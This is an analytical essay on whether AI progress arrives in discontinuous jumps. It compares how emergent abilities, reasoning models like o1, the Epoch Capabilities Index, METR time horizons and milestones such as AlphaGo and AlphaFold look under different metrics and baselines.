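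An emergent ability in this sense need not be a discontinuity. Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes, while the years-ahead-of-trend measure compares results from different dates. If the largest models grow elevenfold in a year, an ability that appears over a tenfold increase in size takes about a year to arrive. An ability that smaller models lack entirely is also a step from zero to one, and AI Impacts excludes such steps. Someone in the discussion with Barnett suggested OpenAI's revenue as a better measure of GPT-3's importance, but it has the same problem, because any product's revenue jumps when it first goes on sale.

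The gaps between model sizes can also make a smooth change look abrupt. The two largest models Brown and colleagues trained had 13 billion and 175 billion weights. If an ability improves steadily over that range, a chart of the results will show a single jump. One participant in the discussion thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic, and worried that a more dangerous ability could likewise be well developed in the first model to show it.

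### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many emergent abilities are a "mirage" created by the way researchers score the tests. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is exactly right. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer of 20 tokens is exactly right only if all 20 are. If each token is right with probability p and the errors are independent,

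chance of an exact match = p^20

Suppose that a company releases a better model every year, and that the accuracy per token rises smoothly from 80% to 98%.

| Year | Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 1 | 85% | 44% | 4% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

On the 20-token task, the model seems almost incapable for two years and then suddenly learns. The last step adds only 3 points to per-token accuracy but 31 points to the exact-match score. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about any score of the form x^n and notes that testing only a few models makes the effect look stronger.

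How far ahead of trend a model is also depends on the score used. The same year 3 model is exactly on trend in accuracy per token, but in exact match, compared with the progress of the first two years, it is 0.4 years ahead on the 5-token task and 3.3 years ahead on the 20-token task.

Small tests add to the effect. A model with a 1% chance of getting each question right will probably score zero on a 50-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent jumps disappear if one uses a smoother score or better statistics. They also deliberately produced sudden-looking abilities in image-processing networks through their choice of score.

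Their argument fits the LAMBADA results less well. LAMBADA answers are one word long, which leaves little room for errors to multiply. Few-shot prompting also lowered accuracy in smaller models but raised it in larger ones, and rescaling a single score cannot turn a loss into a gain.

### Changes that survive a different score

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected that a smoother score can hide a real change. One of the scores used against emergence is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always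 gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues conclude that a multiple-choice score should measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, which a smoothly improving score may not do.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" found that some abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a certain level, even when they are measured with continuous scores. It therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would partly answer Gwern, because it ties abilities to the quantity that scaling laws predict. But researchers can find the threshold for an ability only after some model has crossed it.

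*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that emergence disappears when tasks are scored differently. Its counterexamples are modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and conversion to and from the phonetic alphabet. This shows that changing the score doesn't smooth every curve, but these abilities might still look gradual if researchers trained many more models of intermediate size.

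Others doubt emergence for a reason unrelated to scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If so, larger models apply general skills to more tasks without gaining a separate skill for each. That matters for understanding the models, but it doesn't change whether a task went from impossible to possible.

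*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. It describes the same pattern as Schaeffer and colleagues, in which exact-match scores jump while the probability that models assign to the correct tokens changes smoothly.

All-or-nothing scoring is right for some uses. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer program with one wrong token may not run. Someone who needs a working 20-token command gets almost nothing from the year 1 model in the table and a usable tool from the year 4 model. For a translation or a summary, an answer that is 95% right is nearly as good as a perfect one, so partial credit measures its usefulness better.

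Even where usefulness does jump, the smooth curve underneath might make the jump predictable. Anyone who knew in year 2 that accuracy per token was 90% and rising by 5 points a year could have predicted the exact-match score of 36% in year 3. But that requires measuring accuracy per token on the task while models are still failing it. The loss on general text doesn't provide that number for any one task, because it is an average over all the text.

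## Reasoning models since 2024

Until 2024, the main way to get a better language model was to train a bigger one on more text. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Other companies soon released "reasoning models" of their own, and by 2025 nearly every leading model was one.

### What o1 did differently

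A language model that has to answer a hard maths problem at once must work out the answer before it writes the first token. If it first writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, it can use each step in the next one. Earlier models could do this when a user asked, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a good result more likely. DeepMind had also used it to train AlphaGo's policy network. OpenAI published few details but reported that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when it was stuck.

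The table compares o1 and its early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. Each model had one attempt per question on the three tests scored in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, a maths competition for strong US school students | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests (Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
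| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were very large in maths and programming but small on MMLU. People who compared answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks.

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the computing power used in training and in answering. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score from 74% to 83%, and using another program to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Developers could now improve a reasoning model's score by using more computing power on each question, as well as by building a bigger model.

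### o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests are a poor way to measure a trend because models tend to reach the top of each one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150.

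A maths index that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) scaled to match the ECI shows how one can put models that took different tests on a single scale. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a model one unit better has 73%. This is the formula behind Elo ratings, with questions in place of opponents. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two.

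Between GPT-4 (125.8 points, March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024), the record rose by 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.2, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.4. The calculation for o1-preview is

(135.2 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 = 1.4 years ahead of trend

where 0.23 years is the time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same calculation puts o1-mini 1.7 years ahead. These scores come from data that Epoch AI collected up to December 2025, which go back far enough to try other baselines.

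| First model in the trend | Date | Score | Points a year to June 2024 | o1-preview, years ahead | o1-mini, years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

o1 looks most sudden when the trend starts at GPT-4, because GPT-4 was itself a big advance and the record hardly moved in the year after it, which makes the trend look slow. Starting the trend a year earlier or later cuts o1-preview's lead to less than a year.

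GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The upper end is higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so using it would make the past rate negative. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI revised GPT-4's score to 126.2, o1-preview's to 135.8 and o1-mini's to 136.6. With those figures, o1-preview is 1.7 years ahead and o1-mini is 2.0 years ahead.

The forum post *General capability* raises a more basic objection to calculations like these. The size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, depends on modelling assumptions, so an ECI gain from 130 to 135 may not be the same amount of progress as one from 145 to 150. Nobody has a better unit, but differences of a few months between two estimates shouldn't be taken seriously.

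The jump in September 2024 was not robust. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models that did not reason at length, and its 90% prediction interval for mid-September, 127.4 to 137.8 points, includes the scores of both o1-preview and o1-mini. The line uses models released up to February 2025, so someone judging at the time would have had less data and more reason to be unsure. The first clear break was the full o1, which scored 142.7 on its release in December 2024, when the top of the interval was 139.2.

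### A faster trend

In the first of two analyses dating the speed-up, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit. That date was 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview came out. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

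The early date may come from the method. If the record jumps in September and then rises faster, the best fit of two connected lines will bend some months before the jump. One entry also looks misdated. The older data list Gemini 1.5 Pro under May 2024 with 132.3 points, while the newer edition gives the May version 127.2 points and the September version 132.7. If the older data gave the September score to the May model, they show the record rising about four months too early, which would also make the speed-up seem to start earlier than it did.

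Epoch AI later compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape of the speed-up is still uncertain.

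In the September 2026 edition, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 points on the day o1-preview came out, and the older line stood at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate of roughly 6 points a year. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, and more than 13 of those points came from the faster rate. The change of pace was much more important than the small initial jump, as on ImageNet after AlexNet.

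Progress has been steady since then. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 points. Each was within about two points of the straight line, so none was more than two months early or late.

Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an 11-week investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models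 alone fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Whether AI is now speeding up AI research is a separate question that matters for takeoff.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI built a fourth measure from WeirdML, a machine learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best, with no sign of acceleration. The test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up. But the three measures that sped up consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so reinforcement learning works well.

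### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this figure describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works.

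The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so doubling time is a natural measure of its speed. METR (2026) gives it for three periods, using its original 170 tasks and a revised set of 228.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold. Trends that start later look faster, as one would expect if the pace has increased. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

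On this measure, o1-preview was slightly behind trend. In the figures Epoch AI lists for the original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every eight and a half months. At that pace, o1-preview, at 22.2 minutes, should have arrived about three weeks earlier than it did. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, passed it in October with 29.6 minutes. The full o1 reached 39.2 minutes in December, about three months ahead of the old trend.

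The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Only 31 of the revised tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By early 2026 METR considered even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Understanding AI notes that METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or eleven months of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so a model could be half a year ahead of trend without anyone being able to tell. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

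Estimates of time horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A claim about a jump therefore depends on the horizons of individual models, which are much less certain than the rate of progress.

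The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If Fithian is right, their later progress was harder to achieve, and the real speed-up was larger than the doubling times suggest.

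In November 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to a second-hand summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

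Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models can do only much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could do for its staff with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and the data come from the companies themselves. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, so progress on them doesn't necessarily mean equal progress in a job.

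### Tests that went from almost nothing to almost everything

Scores on some individual tests have risen much more sharply than the ECI or METR's horizons. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it put the best model at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Astra's 62.7% comes from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model. With OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

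Three results allow an estimate of how far Astra was ahead of trend, but the answer depends entirely on the scale. In raw percentage points, the record rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July, and Astra added 32.5 points in 41 days, which puts it three months ahead of trend. Test-combining formulas like the one above use the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, a rise from 0.5% to 30% is much bigger than one from 30% to 63%, and Astra was almost exactly on trend.

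A baseline this short can also produce absurd results. If a model had scored 0.7% in May, the past rate would have been 1.2 points a year, and Astra's 62.7% would have been more than fifty years ahead of trend on a test less than six months old. The ImageNet record before AlexNet was also thin, with only two results, but those programs could already label most of the pictures. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began close to zero, and AI Impacts reasonably excludes steps from zero to one.

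Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, rose almost as far in fourteen months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score as about 5% when the set came out in July 2025 and 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the set. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as mistakes, so the corrections alone may have raised scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all of those correctly, its corrected score would have been under 50%.

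Sharp rises are normal for such tests. Their designers choose problems that current models can't solve, so scores start near zero, and each test covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Once models reach that range, a year of steady improvement can take them from one end to the other. The ECI can still rise steadily by 14 points a year, for the same reason Gwern gave to explain the smooth fall in perplexity.

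When a test has no useful history, a written forecast can serve as the baseline. In 2026, researchers measured how long a task models can do without any chain of thought (their no-CoT time horizon) and extrapolated the trend from 2019 through April 2026. Their median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They later tested Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a level they had expected around 2030 arrived in 2026. Astra was roughly three years early, further ahead than o1 was on any baseline above, even though it couldn't write out its reasoning in this test. But Astra could do nearly all of the tasks in the set, which makes its horizon hard to estimate, and plausible values run from 8 minutes to an hour. At 8 minutes, it would have been less than two years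 early.

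## How metric and baseline change the size of a jump

For almost every result, the number of years ahead of trend depends on the scale, baseline and dates used, so the table shows the smallest and largest estimates. It leaves out estimates that depend on an invented number, such as the illustrative gain of 2 points for the decade when protein prediction was flat. In the last column, "jump" means that the result stood out from earlier records, even if it was less than ten years ahead.

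| Result | Metric | Baseline | Lowest | Highest | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Rybka 3, 2008 | Chess Elo | 1985–2007 | 2 | 4 | Jump, then slower progress |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | Go Elo | Three decades to 2013, or 1997–2012 | 2.5 | 11 | Jump |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 (all four versions combined) | Go Elo or stones | Same | 5 | 28 | Both |
| Deep speech recogniser, 2011 | Switchboard word error rate | 1993–2002, or 2002–2011 | 2 | 33 | Rate change |
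| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet error rate | 2010–2011, or 2010–2012 | 3 | 17 | Rate change |
| Neural translation records, 2014–2016 | Human ratings or BLEU | 2007–2012 | 2 | 6 | Rate change |
| Google Translate's switch, 2016 | Human ratings | 2007–2012, or Google's claim about the previous ten years | 4 | 10 | Jump |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | GDT on the hardest targets | 2014–2016, or 1994–2016 | 0 | 29 | Rate change |
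| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | GDT on the hardest targets | 2014–2016, or 1994–2016 | 0.7 | 84 | Both |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Penn Treebank perplexity | 2014–2018 | 0.3 | 2 | Rate change |
| GPT-3, 2020 | LAMBADA accuracy | 2019–2020 | 2 | 5 | Jump, on a weak baseline |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | February to June 2024, or March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.2 | 1.7 | Both, mainly rate change |

The figures of 28 for AlphaGo Zero and 29 for AlphaFold are new. The first uses the slower past rate of 107 Elo points a year for all four versions. The second, like the 84 for AlphaFold 2, measures progress as the share of the remaining shortfall that the program removed.

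All of the lowest figures are 5 years or less, and seven of the twelve highest are at least 10 years. Whether those seven results were substantial discontinuities depends on choices that the data don't settle.

### Which choices matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing each choice while keeping the others fixed, using the case where that choice is easiest to isolate.

| Choice | Case | Years ahead one way | Years ahead the other way | Ratio |
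| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the baseline | AlphaFold 2 | 0.7 (2014) | 28 (1994) | 40 |
| Treatment of a score's ceiling | AlphaFold 2 | 28 (points gained) | 84 (share of the shortfall removed) | 3 |
| Date of the last record | AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 2.5 (March 2012) | 6.1 (October 2015) | 2.4 |
| Publishing in stages or all at once | AlphaGo | 4.8 (largest single step) | 10.7 (all four steps) | 2.2 |
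| Broad or narrow test | GPT-3 | 2.2 (perplexity) | almost 5 (LAMBADA) | 2.2 |
| Shape of the curve | AlexNet | 2.9 (raw error rate) | 5.7 (reciprocal) | 2 |

The baseline matters by far the most. The formula divides by the past rate of progress, so a nearly flat baseline can make almost any gain look enormous, as slow progress in the 2000s did for speech recognition. The last four choices have effects too similar to rank with any confidence.

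Dividing the data into several trends can also create discontinuities. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it fitted one straight line to all of them. When it used several shorter lines, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Grace explains that the rate of progress changed sharply several times, but the changes came so close together that no single record was far from the long-run average. She thinks there is a case for trusting short trends when they are as well defined as these. She also found discontinuities in all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one.

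If we measure progress as the shortfall from a ceiling, the size of a jump depends on where the ceiling is. No program had scored above 95 on the hardest protein targets, and if the real limit is 95 rather than 100, AlphaFold 2 goes from 84 years ahead of the 1994 to 2016 trend to about 103, which makes it a large discontinuity.

The formula subtracts the time since the last record instead of dividing by it. An error in that record's date can therefore change the answer by at most the number of years in doubt, which is about three and a half for AlphaGo.

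The timing of publication affects the size of a jump because a trend includes only public results. If DeepMind had said nothing about AlphaGo until October 2017, the public record would have shown one jump of 10.7 years instead of four smaller ones. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that a chart of DeepMind's internal Go ratings from 2014 to 2018 would have looked continuous, however sudden AlphaGo seemed to everyone else.

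Narrow tests tend to jump more than broad ones because combining many tests averages out their jumps. Grace expected something like this, for example that the top speed of Volkswagens would be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, but she wasn't sure it held. She noticed that a broad measure can also jump when a narrow trend that has been rising smoothly overtakes it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds for years before rockets could cross an ocean, so someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump. AlexNet fits this pattern, since convolutional networks had already been setting records on small images but did not appear in the ImageNet results until someone entered one.

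The shape of the curve matters least in these cases, partly because their baselines are short. Different curves diverge much more over long periods. Grace put the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of the trend in Royal Navy warship size, assuming linear or exponential growth. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Against the hyperbola, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

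The choice of rating scale is partly a convention. Princeton CITP describes a rating called ExpElo, the exponential of an Elo rating. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but the predictions are identical. A program that gains 200 Elo points a year slightly more than triples its ExpElo each year. AlphaGo is the same number of years ahead of the trend on both scales if one fits a straight line to Elo and an exponential to ExpElo. But a straight line fitted to ten years of ExpElo ratings growing at that rate would put the version that beat Fan Hui almost 11,000 years ahead.

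Few people would make that mistake with Go, but it is easier with newer measures. *General capability* points out that if AI ability rises in proportion to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was bigger than all the progress before it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same models lie on a fairly shallow straight line.

### Chasing the record

Progress on AI benchmarks may be smooth partly because of how researchers work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that people often stop improving a program once it beats the record, because a new record is enough for a paper. The next team then builds on that result, so a powerful idea first appears as a small improvement, and the rest of its gains come later in other people's results.

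Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers. It was a large advance, and removing it would greatly harm modern networks even after retuning. But the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet top-5 error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The winning error rate was then falling by about 40% a year, so this was less than three weeks of progress. Greenblatt concluded that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to how AI will advance when far more money is at stake and researchers' incentives may be very different. He acknowledged that teams beat the record by a wide margin when they easily can, as they did with ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner.

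One commenter objected that ImageNet percentages mean little once programs score above 90%, since some labels are wrong, and that the real progress had moved elsewhere. Another agreed that the incentives behind benchmark records add more points to the curve but doubted that they prevent discontinuities. A third saw little difference between these incentives and those that will lead to AGI, because many people will be working hard for even tiny improvements before AGI too. Someone replied that researchers may not search for ideas efficiently, so a simple and very powerful discovery could still come late.

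The milestones in the first table fit Greenblatt's argument reasonably well, though they can't prove it. DeepMind was trying to beat the best human players, so it had no reason to stop once AlphaGo was slightly better than Crazy Stone. AlphaFold 2 entered a contest held every two years, so its developers had no reason to publish small improvements in between. Both ended up far ahead of their rivals. But on ImageNet, dozens of teams were entering by 2014 and the record fell every year. Record-chasing mostly affects the size of single steps, so it can hide a jump but can't easily hide a change in the rate of progress. If one team takes only part of an idea's benefit and others take the rest within a year or two, the average pace over several years is about the same.

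### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace noticed that discontinuities and changes in the speed of progress tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In one of her examples, argon flashes caused a discontinuity in the brightness of artificial light in 1943, and at about that time progress sped up from around 0.5% a year to an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. If the link is real, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress is probably coming. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

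Part of the link follows from the arithmetic. Suppose that progress suddenly becomes k times as fast, with no jump in level, and that the next record comes T years after the last. The formula then gives

years ahead of trend = (k − 1) × T

If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, that record will be 18 years ahead of the old trend, even though there was no sudden jump. When records are rare, as in many of the historical trends, even a moderate speed-up will show up as a discontinuity. The 14 in 15 figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that sudden leaps cause faster progress.

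For deep learning, the same formula explains why rate changes usually came without substantial discontinuities. On the logarithmic scale, the winning ImageNet error rate fell about 5.7 times as fast from 2012 to 2015 as it had from 2010 to 2011. With one year between contests, that change of pace alone would put the first result 4.7 years ahead of the earlier trend. AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead, so its result can be explained without a real jump. With yearly records, a ten-year discontinuity would have required progress to become at least eleven times as fast.

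Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became about 2.3 times as fast with the reasoning models. Because o1-preview came out less than three months after the previous record, the faster pace alone would have put it about four months ahead of the old trend. Epoch AI also found a one-off jump in performance, so the faster pace does not explain all of the improvement.

METR's time horizons also suggest a change of pace. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line with one that bends, using a test that penalises the bent line's extra parameters. After repeating the comparison thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the data, it concludes that the bent line clearly fits better. It warns that METR's method might have produced the bend, and the Epoch Capabilities Index starts with GPT-4, which is too late to check this.

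But a jump does not guarantee faster progress afterward. Chess is the clearest counterexample. Deep Rybka 3 was a few years ahead of the trend in 2008, and the top rating then rose at half its earlier pace. AlphaGo's progress also slowed after AlphaGo Master. On ImageNet, AI Impacts found that performance kept improving up to 2020, but more slowly than before.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

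The ranges in the first table give a reason to doubt claims that a milestone was on trend, since someone who already knows the result can probably find a combination of metric and baseline that makes it look ordinary. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their September debate, Yudkowsky argued that one can always look back over a technology's history and find some step that was continuous. He wrote that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go performance. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten made the same objection to the Go ratings from inside DeepMind, which cover a single company and four of the 54 years of research on computer Go. The commenter argued that some group, period or metric will always fit a straight line.

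Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Once researchers find the right measure, they see that the AI improved at the same rate throughout, but this discovery would not have helped anyone beforehand.

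When Christiano asked whether one could measure the yearly rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested several measures, including how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls and how quickly results improve for a fixed investment. For Go, he said he would plot Elo against time or research spending. He expected AlphaGo to look fine on such a graph, though he said he didn't know the history in much detail. He called this more a prediction than an account of the past, but he knew enough of the history that he shouldn't get much credit for it.

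The dates give Christiano some support. Grace published her estimate of one stone a year in 2013, more than two years before AlphaGo's announcement, so nobody chose it to make AlphaGo look predictable. Word error rates, GDT, BLEU and the ImageNet error rate were also standard measures before the results in the table. But AI Impacts chose its logarithmic and reciprocal scales for ImageNet after AlexNet's result was known, though it reported all three answers. Epoch AI built its maths index in 2026, when it already had the reasoning models' scores.

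Hindsight can also exaggerate a jump. Someone who wants the 2011 speech network to look revolutionary can start the trend in 2002 and get a jump of 22 or 33 years. AI Impacts chose trends partly because they seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

Even a measure agreed on in advance can miss what matters. AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 raised the best score on the hardest protein targets by fairly similar amounts. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, while AlphaFold was not. The score didn't show in advance where that threshold was.

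One way to guard against choosing a curve in hindsight is to test how well it predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI did this with its eight curves, adding one result at a time. It also prepared the data in four ways, because companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster even when they don't. It reached the same main conclusions with all four. But each curve needed at least four or five results to start with, so the method could not have been used for ImageNet in 2012, when there were only two.

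Another protection is to predict what the graph will look like before seeing it. Six days after the first debate, in the conversation published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he expected neural networks that evaluate positions to cause a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs over time. They did not cause one on the Swedish rating list.

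## Sudden investment in neglected problems

One explanation for results that arrive ahead of trend is that somebody suddenly spent much more on the task than anyone had before. If only a few hobbyists and university researchers work on a problem, their limited time and money keep progress slow. A rich company that takes up the same problem can do many years of that work in one or two, so the record jumps because effort did. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing a milestone with a *resource-adjusted trend*, which is the progress expected after allowing for changes in hardware, staff, data and money.

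### AlphaGo's team and hardware

Brundage made this case in March 2016, just before the match against Lee Sedol. He counted 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. DeepMind's largest cluster had 1,920 processors, while he found no program other than Facebook's that ran on more than about 36. No other project in computer Go had involved as much effort, and he thought IBM's Deep Blue and Watson, its quiz-show program, were closer comparisons. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone sets a large team with a lot of hardware against a small team with modest hardware, and he suggested tracking separate records for the two kinds of project.

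Longer neglect also makes the eventual jump bigger, because hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Brundage thought AlphaGo's algorithms could not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one jump.

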